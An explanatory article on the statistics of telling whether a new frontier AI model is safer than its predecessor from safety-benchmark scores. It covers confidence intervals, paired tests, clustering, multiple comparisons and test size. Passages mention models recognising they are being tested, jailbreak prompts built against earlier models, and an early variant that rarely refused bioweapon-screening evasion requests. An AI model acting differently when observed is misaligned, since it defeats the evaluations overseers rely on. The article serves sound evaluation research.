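# Can benchmark scores show that one frontier AI model is safer than the last?

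## What a safety score is and when two scores differ

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or scenarios used to measure how often an AI model behaves harmfully. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, run these tests before a release and publish the results in a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. The card usually lists the new model's scores beside those of its predecessor, and readers take the difference as a sign of progress or decline. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have also begun to rely on these results.

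Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a new model, B, to replace model A. B responded safely to 99% of 400 harmful prompts and A to 98%, so B failed on four and A on eight. These percentages alone don't show that B is safer. For that conclusion to hold, the four-prompt difference must reflect more than luck, both models must have taken the same test under the same conditions, the grading must not have favoured B, and the prompts must represent the harms people worry about.

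### From one response to a benchmark score

An item is one test prompt or scenario together with the rule for scoring the response. A judge, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, applies that rule. The harm rate is the share of trials in which the judge scores the response as harmful, and the benchmark score is an average over all the items. When the items are pass/fail, the score is 100% minus the harm rate, so a score of 99% means a harm rate of 1%.

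Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions, usually without reporting uncertainty. Some scores are averages of averages. HELM Safety, which *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines, averages five benchmark scores into one, which can stay the same while one component improves and another gets worse.

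Kaur argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers try to elicit harm, the scoring rule, the attacker they have in mind and how they sample prompts. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows that which of two models is safer on the same test can depend on where people use them. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives a model before the user types anything), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 99.53% against 98.54% for Opus 5.

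A benchmark's harm rate is also not the rate at which users encounter harm. Yu and colleagues recommend the term "empirical rate" over "probability" for this reason, and suggest estimating exposure by multiplying the share of a given type of request that a model does not refuse by how common that type is in real traffic. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hate and toxicity requests. Hate and toxicity requests were also nearly three times as common, so the estimated exposure was about 7 in 100,000 queries for hate and toxicity, compared with 1 in 100,000 for self-harm. The method is crude because it treats every answer that is not a refusal as harmful, but the direction of the correction seems right.

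Safety tests come in six main kinds:

- Tests of refusal present openly harmful requests, often one message long, and count how often the model helps.
- Over-refusal tests present harmless requests on sensitive subjects and count how often the model declines.
- In simulated conversations a second AI model plays a user who steers towards harm over many turns, and the judge grades the whole exchange.
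- Agent tasks give the model tools such as a browser or an email account, and the judge scores what the model does as well as what it writes.
- Automated behavioural audits run the model through many invented situations and rate the transcripts for traits such as misleading users or cooperating with misuse.
- Monitoring of real use looks for harmful behaviour in actual traffic after the model has gone into service, inside the company or outside it.

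The first two belong together, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests and be useless.

### True score and error

Psychologists and educational testers have long faced the problem of inferring a stable attribute from a wobbly score. Their oldest formal answer, classical test theory, rests on one equation:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a test-taker would get if the same measurement were repeated endlessly. The error is the difference between one result and that average. Jo and Wilson (2025) observe in *Position* that nearly all AI evaluations implicitly use this measurement model when they report a plain average. The model's assumptions are that the error averages out to zero and is uncorrelated with the true score.

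For two models, subtraction gives:

observed difference = difference in true scores + difference in errors

The company sees the left-hand side and wants to know about the first term on the right.

Part of the error is random and comes from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, so another draw of 400 prompts would have given different scores. The model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, attributes this variation to response sampling, hardware, and chance events in the environments where agents act. AI judges add further uncertainty.

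Whether repeating the test helps depends on which source dominates. B's four failures might come from four prompts that it fails every time. Running the test again would then produce the same four failures, and the company could learn more only by using new prompts. Or B might have a 1% chance of failing on each of the 400 prompts, in which case a second run would produce a different handful of failures, and repeated runs would make the estimate more precise. Miller works out a case between these extremes, in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items. Randomness in the responses then makes up two-thirds of the variance of the score, so repetition can remove at most two-thirds of it.

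Systematic error pushes the score the same way every time, so more data does not shrink it. If a judge misses one harmful response in ten, it will keep missing them however often the test is repeated, so the true score includes the judge's leniency. The word "true" can therefore mislead, because a true score reflects the procedure, which may be flawed. Jo and Wilson add terms to the equation to make such effects visible. These terms cover the phrasing of an item, settings such as the degree of randomness in the model's sampling, and context such as the system prompt, each of which can shift performance in a way that does not average out.

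Mistakes in running a test have the same effect. Nearly three weeks after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original runs. Using ten times as many questions under the wrong configuration would have made the scores more precise without correcting the error.

A systematic error that affects two models equally cancels out when their scores are compared. A judge who is a little too strict with both models lowers both scores but may leave the gap about right. The error distorts the comparison when it affects one model more than the other. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could plausibly cause this kind of error. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures. In 43% of audit transcripts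 for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge with access to the model's internal workings connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. If that awareness makes a model behave better, part of any improvement between the two comes from being tested. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect, and without one nobody can subtract it.

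### How far chance can reach

The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance in sampling. For a score of 98% on 400 independent items, it is about 0.7 percentage points, and for 99% it is about half a point. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the score, so model A's runs from about 96.6% to 99.4%. The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true score. The interval allows only for random error, and a biased judge can shift all of it away from the true score.

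A false alarm is a finding of a difference where none exists. Suppose two models have the same harm rate, 1.5%, and their failures are independent. If each is tested on 400 prompts, their failure counts will differ by at least four in about three comparisons out of ten, so a gap like the company's is common between models with the same harm rate. Testers conventionally set the threshold for declaring a difference so that each comparison of equal models has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Anthropic tests harmful requests in 16 policy areas, and 16 independent comparisons of equal models at that threshold would produce at least one false alarm more than half the time.

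The opposite mistake is missing a real difference. A test's power is its probability of detecting a difference of a given size when one exists. Suppose A's true harm rate is 2% and B's is 1%. With 400 prompts and independent failures, the usual test would detect this difference only about one time in five. A result of "no significant difference" from such a weak test is almost no evidence that the two models are equally safe.

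### Why successive models are a hard case

It is easy to compare a careful model with a reckless one, but consecutive releases from one company tend to be much closer in safety. They can also follow each other quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1.

On many tests both models rarely fail, so a few items decide which one scores higher. OpenAI reports 99.99% for GPT-6 Astra on tests of whether users can override a developer's instructions, which leaves the next model almost no room to show an improvement. But in simulated workplaces, without added instructions on when to ask for confirmation, OpenAI found unintended harmful outcomes in 18.8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor, and 3.4% for Astra. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide unless the test was tiny, and the remaining doubts are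 mostly about systematic error.

Successive models also share methods. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for the two models before it. Models with similar training probably pass and fail many of the same prompts. Comparing their results prompt by prompt can then remove some of the noise from the choice of prompts, but a prompt that both models pass or both fail doesn't help tell them apart.

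Safety benchmarks tend to favour newer models because older models' failures shape the test. OpenAI built its main benchmark of challenging conversations around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. It generated its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) using attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, and it says it therefore expects those earlier models to score lower. Suppose models A and B each fail on 2% of a large pool of prompts, independently of each other. On a benchmark made up only of the prompts A failed, A scores zero and B scores about 98%, although neither is safer than the other. Real benchmarks are less lopsided, but they are biased in the same direction.

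Those failures also shape training. OpenAI drew half of its jailbreak prompts from an attacker that had produced no training data. This is a sensible guard against training for the test, but the model still has the advantage of facing prompts aimed at another model's weak spots. A developer can also correct a model in response to a test within a single release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its external filters off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. The testers reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. The repair is welcome, but after such a correction, a perfect score on the test is weaker evidence about requests that the test does not contain.

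### Three questions about two models

"Is B safer?" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence. Kaur notes that laboratories compare their results with either earlier versions or set thresholds, which covers two of these meanings.

One question is whether B differs from A at all. A developer who wants to announce an improvement has to answer it. In the example the answer is unclear, because a 95% interval for the gap in harm rates runs from nearly three points in B's favour to a little under one point against it.

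A release decision may require only evidence that B is no worse than A by more than a stated margin. The same data are sufficient for a margin of one percentage point, because the interval excludes an increase in harm that large. But that margin may be too wide, since A's observed harm rate was 2% and a one-point increase would raise it by half. A company that sees the results before choosing its margin can also set one that almost any model would pass.

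The remaining question is whether B's harm rate is below a fixed limit, regardless of A's. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 under the same test procedure, B fails, because a model that safe would have less than a one in a thousand chance of giving four harmful responses in 400. So the company could truthfully report, from one test, that B shows no clear improvement over A, that it is not worse by as much as a point, and that its harm rate is well above the limit.

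## Putting an interval on the difference between two models

The interval given above for the gap between models A and B used only the two totals, eight failures and four. A company that has the results for each prompt can often narrow the interval, though it may also find that the original was too narrow. Much current practice follows Miller, who calculates a standard error for each score, corrects for prompts that come in related groups, collects repeated responses to each prompt, and compares the two models prompt by prompt. The formulas have held up, but later work has mostly found conditions in which they need more data than a safety test supplies, especially when failures are few or the prompts come from a handful of sources.

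### From two scores to one difference

If a model's average score on n independent pass/fail items is s, its standard error is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

For items graded on a scale, the variance of the item scores replaces s(1 − s). The formula gives 0.70 percentage points for A and 0.50 for B. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 1.96, or roughly two.

When two sets of results are independent, their variances add:

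SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

In the example, the standard error of the difference is 0.86 points. The 95% half-width is about 1.7 points, so the interval for B's advantage runs from −0.7 to +2.7 points. Anyone can calculate this interval from published totals, even if the two models answered different random samples of prompts.

But A and B answered the same 400 prompts. A draw that happens to contain many hard prompts lowers both scores together, and that shared bad luck says nothing about which model is safer. Miller removes it by taking the difference d between the two models' scores on each item and treating those differences as the data:

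paired SE = √( variance of d / n )

The same result comes from √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B ), where r is the correlation between the two models' item scores.

Suppose that three of B's four failures were on prompts that A also failed. Then A alone failed on five prompts, B alone failed on one, and the difference is zero on the other 394. The paired standard error is 0.61 points and the half-width is about 1.2, so the interval runs from −0.2 to +2.2. The correlation between the two models' scores is 0.52, so pairing halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of prompts would. Pairing would not narrow the interval if the models' failures were uncorrelated, and would widen it if they were negatively correlated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work by Wang that found paired analysis can be several times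 more powerful.

McNemar's test doesn't assume that errors follow a normal curve. It uses only the discordant prompts, those on which exactly one model failed. If the models were equally safe, each discordant prompt would be as likely to be A's failure as B's, like a fair coin toss. With six discordant prompts, 14 of the 64 possible outcomes are splits of five to one or more uneven. The p-value for a five-to-one split, the probability of a result at least this uneven between equally safe models, is therefore about 0.22, above the usual false-alarm threshold of 0.05.

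The totals of eight and four are compatible with anything from no shared failures to four:

| Shared failures | A alone failed | B alone failed | B's advantage, with 95% half-width | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 1.0 ± 1.7 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 1.0 ± 1.5 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 ± 1.2 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 ± 0.98 | 0.125 |

No row has an exact p-value below 0.05. Outsiders can therefore tell from the totals alone that the difference is unresolved, even though companies rarely publish the item-level results needed for a paired comparison.

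In the last row the two methods disagree. The interval just excludes zero, but the exact test shows no significant difference, because four fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The exact test is more reliable here. Its p-value cannot fall below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant prompts, and with exactly six, all must favour the same model. The test is somewhat strict, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, prefers the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. That lowers the p-value to 0.125 for five against one and to 0.06 for four against none. Both are still above 0.05, so the example stays unresolved.

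### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

A's interval, which ends at 99.4%, overlaps B's, which runs from about 98.0% to 100%. This overlap does not show that the models perform the same, because each interval describes one model's score and the claim is about the difference between the two scores.

Suppose that each score has a standard error of one point and that the results are independent. The two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are about 3.9 points apart, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap reaches about 2.8 points, because independent errors partly cancel. If the models took the same test and their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 2.0 points is enough. A three-point gap would be statistically significant even though the two intervals overlap. Waiting for the intervals to separate lowers the false-alarm rate for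 two independent, equally precise scores from 5% to about 0.6%, but it also raises the chance of missing real differences, including declines in safety.

The overlap rule is still in use. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) advises testers to declare a difference only when intervals do not overlap. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adopts the same rule and adds that two models perform equivalently if one's interval lies wholly inside the other's. This addition seems worse than the original rule. Testing a model on fewer items widens its interval, so a tester could collect less evidence until that interval contains the other model's, and then conclude that the two are equivalent. A sounder approach is to fix a margin in advance, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does, and check whether the interval for the difference lies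 inside it.

### When failures are few

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve, with a closer fit as the number of results grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, asked how many results are enough. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%, and for each rate simulated 200 tests each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time, and the percentage was lower for smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which testers build by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

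Safety tests are harder than this simulation because their true pass rates are close to 100%. When a model records no failures, s(1 − s) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though the true rate is still uncertain. If a model's true harm rate is 1%, more than a third of 100-prompt tests would record no failures, and the normal-approximation interval would contain the true rate only about 63% of the time. With 400 prompts, it would do so about 91% of the time. "A few hundred" is therefore not a safe threshold when failures are rare. The number of failures matters more than the number of prompts, and B's four are too few for this approximation.

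Bowyer and colleagues consider three replacements for a single model's score:

- The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at that candidate rate instead of at the observed one.
- The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than it needs to be.
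- The Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, here one that treats all rates as equally likely, updates it with the data and takes the middle 95% of the result.

For B's four failures in 400, the normal approximation gives a harm rate between 0.0% and 2.0%. Wilson gives 0.4% to 2.5%, Clopper-Pearson 0.3% to 2.5%, and the Bayesian method 0.4% to 2.5%. The choice among these three makes little difference, but all of them give a higher range than the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Bayesian method. They accept that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to tell in advance when a test is large enough, and that the alternatives are no worse on large tests.

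For two models on the same items, they recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the models' results. In Arawjo's simulations, a simpler interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms than the Bayesian method and ran much faster. The Bayesian method also performed worse beyond about 125 items. The Bonett-Price interval adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of items, then applies a formula much like Miller's. In the example, it runs from −0.4 to +2.4 points. In the table's last row, where the normal approximation indicated a difference, it runs from −0.2 to +2.2, which includes zero and so agrees with the exact test. Both papers warn against the bootstrap for small tests. On paired pass/fail data, none of the bootstrap methods that Arawjo tried reached its stated coverage, even at 100 items.

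### Prompts that come in families

The calculations so far treat the 400 prompts as independent, but benchmark builders often produce many prompts from one template or put many requests in the same jailbreak. If a jailbreak works on a model once, it will probably work again, so the tenth prompt with the same template or jailbreak adds less information than the first.

Miller's correction, which he takes from the social sciences, adds the correlations within each group, or cluster, to the ordinary variance:

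clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same cluster, and s̄ is the overall average. When items in a cluster tend to score above or below average together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10.

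Survey statisticians use a shortcut for clusters of equal size, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation between items from the same cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the 400 prompts came from 40 templates with ten prompts each, and ρ were only 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the prompts would give about as much precision as 210 independent ones.

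In a comparison, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the paired differences, not between one model's scores. A template's effect cancels out if it trips both models equally, but not if only B has learned to resist it. If the differences in the example had a ρ of 0.1, the paired half-width would grow from 1.2 points to about 1.6, removing nearly all the gain from pairing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied such a correction to neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, an exam covering 14 subjects. The correction led to stricter verdicts on three of the neighbouring pairs, even though the exam has 12,032 questions.

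Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of clustering on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. There, ρ was 0.74. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true value only 51% of the time. Clustering was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, where the repository typically explained only about 3% of the variation in results. Clustering in a jailbreak benchmark has to be measured, because neither figure can be assumed to apply.

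Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters to work well. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the bootstrap counterpart of Miller's correction, coverage recovered to only 85% with ten templates. With 40 programming tasks from just two repositories, coverage was 53%. With one repository it was zero, because a single cluster gives no evidence about how clusters differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage of the average success rate to between 93% and 98% on the clustered designs. A company that has tested several generations of models on one benchmark already has the data to estimate ρ.

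### Repeated responses and what counts as one observation

Because a model's responses to one prompt vary, testers often collect several. With K responses per item, Miller's variance becomes

variance of the score = ( variance between items + average variance within items / K ) / n

Only the second term shrinks as K grows. In the evenly spread case described earlier, two responses per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but each additional response after that helps much less. Miller also warns against steadying scores by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's responses are. In one of his examples, a temperature of zero raises the true average from 67% to 75%, so the steadier score no longer reflects how the model performs at its original temperature.

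A common mistake is to count every response as an independent observation. In Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts drew a response scored as harmful, with five responses per prompt. The rate by prompt is 4 in 328, or 1.2%. The rate by response is between 0.2% and 1.2%, because 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, depending on how many of the five responses to each of those four prompts were. If all 20 were harmful, the two rates would agree, but treating the 1,640 responses as independent would make the standard error less than half what it should be. Averaging the responses within each prompt, then calculating the standard error across the 328 prompts, corrects this.

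The choice of unit can also create a difference between two identical models. Suppose each of a model's responses has a 1% chance of being harmful, whatever the prompt. Tested once on each of 328 prompts, the model would fail on about three. If it gave five responses per prompt and one harmful response were enough to fail the prompt, it would fail on about 16. A reader who compares "prompts failed" across two system cards needs to know how many responses each company collected per prompt and what counted as failing a prompt.

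The right interval also depends on which prompts the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If A and B each always gave the same response to a given prompt, B would certainly have four fewer failures on these 400 prompts, and only the difference on other prompts would be uncertain. Miller's formulas address the wider population, as a release decision normally should. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ clearly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population, so it is easy to read too much into a claim that doesn't specify which one it covers.

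None of these intervals accounts for variation from the choice of judge or the wording of the judge's instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, included that variation in applications including safety and found that ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the corrected intervals would be two to three times as wide. Only the part of this variation that affects the two models differently should widen the interval on their difference.

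### What hierarchical models add

System cards often divide results into policy areas such as self-harm or weapons. If the 400 prompts covered 16 areas equally, each area would have 25, and a single failure would move its harm rate by four percentage points. Results for a single area are therefore very noisy, but merging the areas hides any in which the new model got worse.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling all the areas and estimating each one separately. It treats the areas' harm rates as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the data, and pulls each area's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where the area has little data. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose the overall harm rate is 2% and the areas are similar enough that the common distribution carries as much weight as 100 extra prompts. An area with three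 failures in 25 prompts has a raw harm rate of 12%. Partial pooling adds two failures and 100 prompts, which gives 5 in 125, or 4%.

HiBayES applies this idea to AI evaluations with Bayesian methods, so each estimate comes with a distribution of plausible values. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the answers is about 78%, close to the reasoning score because there are more reasoning questions. HiBayES puts the overall figure midway between the two domains' scores. Luettgau and colleagues contrast this with a paired t-test, which would require them to discard or invent data to make the two sets equal in size. This comparison is unfair to the older methods, because coding and reasoning questions are not pairs and an ordinary unpaired test can handle sets of unequal size.

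For a simple comparison of two AI models, the gain looks modest. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary reports differences similar to those from t-tests, with more detail about their size and uncertainty. The approach is more useful for agent tests, where each task is expensive and an AI model may always succeed on one task and never on another. On GAIA, a benchmark of such tasks, a statistical model that let the chance of success vary between tasks fitted the data better than one that did not. NIST fitted related statistical models to the results of 22 AI systems on three benchmarks. For the wider population of questions, these gave narrower intervals than simpler methods did, but they required more assumptions.

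These assumptions can fail in ways that matter for safety. If a new model has become dangerous in one policy area, that area no longer resembles the others, and pulling its estimate from 12% down to 4% understates the problem. Reports should therefore show the raw counts beside the pooled estimates. Mistakes in setting up the statistical model can also waste data. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) first fitted a statistical model that included the subject of each question but not the question itself. This lost the benefit of pairing, and the standard error of a difference was 1.57 points. Including the question lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

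### Many comparisons at once

A system card may compare two models on dozens of metrics. If the models are equally safe and 40 independent metrics are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The expected number of false alarms is two. A company looking for an improvement to announce would usually find one.

Metrics on the same two models are rarely independent, which tends to lower the chance of at least one false positive but does not eliminate it. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared all six pairs. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations, compared with the 26% expected if the comparisons were independent. In real results for six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, five of the 15 pairs differed at the 5% level, but only three still did after correction for multiple comparisons.

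The standard corrections differ in what they control:

- Bonferroni divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 40 tests needs a p-value below 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.
- Holm gives the same guarantee but is less strict. The smallest p-value must fall below 0.05/40, the next below 0.05/39, and so on until one fails.
- Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the declared differences. It finds the largest rank k at which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/40, and declares that difference and all those with smaller p-values.

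Suppose the five smallest of 40 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0013, 0.0030 and 0.0048, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni leaves two differences significant, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg all five. For p-values, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method when there are at least 30 items. It resamples the data to estimate how strongly the tests are correlated, which avoids making the correction stricter than necessary. Any correction must cover every comparison the company made. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies its corrections to all pairs, including those a user might prefer not to report.

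Luettgau and colleagues maintain that a hierarchical model needs no such adjustment because it estimates everything at once. Estimating quantities together does not by itself prevent false alarms. Partial pooling helps by pulling extreme results back towards the average, but only to the extent that the metrics belong together. Pooling refusal rates across policy areas is reasonable, but pooling them with over-refusal or an agent's browser mistakes is much harder to defend.

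A Bonferroni correction over 40 metrics widens the paired half-width in the example from 1.2 points to about 2.0, making a real one-point increase in harm even easier to miss. That strictness is appropriate when a company announces an improvement, but less so when testers are looking for new dangers, because ignoring a real decline in safety may be far worse than investigating a false one. One reasonable policy is to apply the correction to claims of improvement, treat any uncorrected sign of decline as a reason to test again, and run the second test on new prompts chosen before anyone sees the results.

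## Choosing the smallest difference that matters and the number of prompts

A tester can estimate how wide an interval will be before running any prompts. The same formulas give the number of prompts needed to detect a chosen difference, using rough guesses at the two models' harm rates and at how often both fail on the same prompts. The formulas don't determine which difference to choose, because that depends on what effect a change in the harm rate would have once people use the model.

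### How large a change matters

Suppose a product receives 100 million queries a day, and one in 10,000 is a harmful request of the kind in the benchmark. If the benchmark's prompts are typical of those 10,000 requests, a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 1.5% means 50 more harmful responses a day. A company willing to accept only ten more would need to detect a rise of a tenth of a point:

smallest difference that matters = extra harmful responses tolerated / relevant requests

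The number of extra harmful responses that is acceptable depends on how severe they are. Ten more rude replies a day might be acceptable, but one more set of usable weapon instructions a year might not be. With the same traffic, one more a year corresponds to a difference of less than 0.00003 percentage points, which no benchmark of realistic size could detect.

The test's acceptable error rates depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Kaur expresses this as a loss ratio, the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from a needless delay. If the ratio is 100, releasing the model has the lower expected loss only when the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 to 100. Most power calculations leave out these losses and allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real difference. Those rates suit a company that wants to announce an improvement, because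 a false alarm would lead it to claim one that hadn't happened. When the company is looking for a decline, a false alarm causes some delay, but a miss puts a more harmful model into service. The usual rates therefore seem the wrong way round for this purpose, and swapping them takes no more prompts.

### From a difference to a number of prompts

Let p_A and p_B be the two true harm rates, and suppose each model answers n independent prompts. The standard error of the observed difference is σ/√n, where σ² = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B). A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate declares an improvement when the observed difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of repetitions, the true difference has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.842 standard errors below its centre. The true difference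 must therefore equal (1.645 + 0.842) × σ/√n, and solving for n gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 6.18 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 3,679 prompts per model. A two-sided test, which can also detect a rise, uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 and takes about 4,670.

The same equation gives the minimum detectable difference when the number of prompts is fixed. With 400 prompts and a true harm rate of 2% for model A, the smallest fall that the company could detect with 80% power is about 1.8 points, from 2% to 0.2% for model B. The smallest detectable rise is larger, about 3.3 points, because results vary more at higher harm rates. If B's harm rate were 4%, double A's, the company would have only an even chance of detecting the increase.

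Whether the target is a relative change or an absolute one makes an enormous difference to the size of the test:

| A's harm rate | Prompts per model to detect half the failures | Prompts per model to detect a fall of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 433 | 35,359 |
| 2% | 1,824 | 8,502 |
| 1% | 3,679 | 3,679 |
| 0.1% | 37,065 | impossible |

The two targets coincide only at a failure rate of 1%. As harm becomes rarer, the number of prompts needed to detect a halving rises roughly in proportion. At low rates, the test needs enough prompts for the old model to fail about 37 times, compared with A's eight failures in the running example.

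A relative target fits a claim such as "half as many harmful responses", but it can hide how many responses that is. Halving a rate of 8% prevents 400 harmful responses in 10,000 requests, while halving a rate of 0.1% prevents five. An absolute target tracks the number of people affected more closely, but it can be too lax when harm is rare. A limit of half a percentage point would let a rate of 0.1% rise sixfold, to 0.6%.

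### What eight safety suites can detect

Kaur estimated the power of eight published safety suites to detect a halving of the harm rate. Without running any models, Kaur assumed a harm rate for an old model and half that rate for a new one, drew both failure counts at random 8,000 times for each suite, and recorded how often a one-sided test at the 5% level found the difference. With an assumed rate of 1%, which Kaur takes as typical of frontier models, no suite reached 80% power:

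| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Far more of the suites had adequate power when the harm was more common. At an assumed rate of 8%, half of them did. This is consistent with the formula, which gives 433 prompts as the number needed to detect a halving of an 8% rate. AdvBench has enough prompts for that, and HarmBench falls just short.

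These percentages reflect the number of prompts in each suite and an assumed harm rate, and Kaur warns against using them to rank the suites by quality. Published harm rates for frontier models are scarce, and a real model's rate on a given suite could be well above or below 1%. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test for over-refusal. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, so its higher power doesn't make it better evidence about harmful behaviour.

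Kaur's simulation makes two simplifications that push its estimates in opposite directions. It treats the prompts as independent, although related prompts carry less information. With the design effect of 1.9 from the earlier example, the number of prompts needed would rise from 3,679 to about 7,000. The simulation also treats the two models' results as unrelated, which ignores the precision gained by giving both models the same prompts.

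### What pairing saves

For a paired comparison, the variance in the sample-size formula becomes

σ² = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2r√[p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)]

where r is again the correlation between the two models' item scores. For the fall from 1% to 0.5%, with a one-sided test and 80% power, the numbers are:

| Correlation | Share of B's failures that A also fails | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
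| 0 | 1% | 3,679 |
| 0.25 | 36% | 2,811 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 1,943 |
| 0.705 (maximum) | 100% | 1,230 |

The correlation can't go higher because the models fail at different rates. Even if A fails every prompt that B fails, A also fails an equal number that B passes. So pairing can cut the number of prompts needed for this comparison by at most a factor of three.

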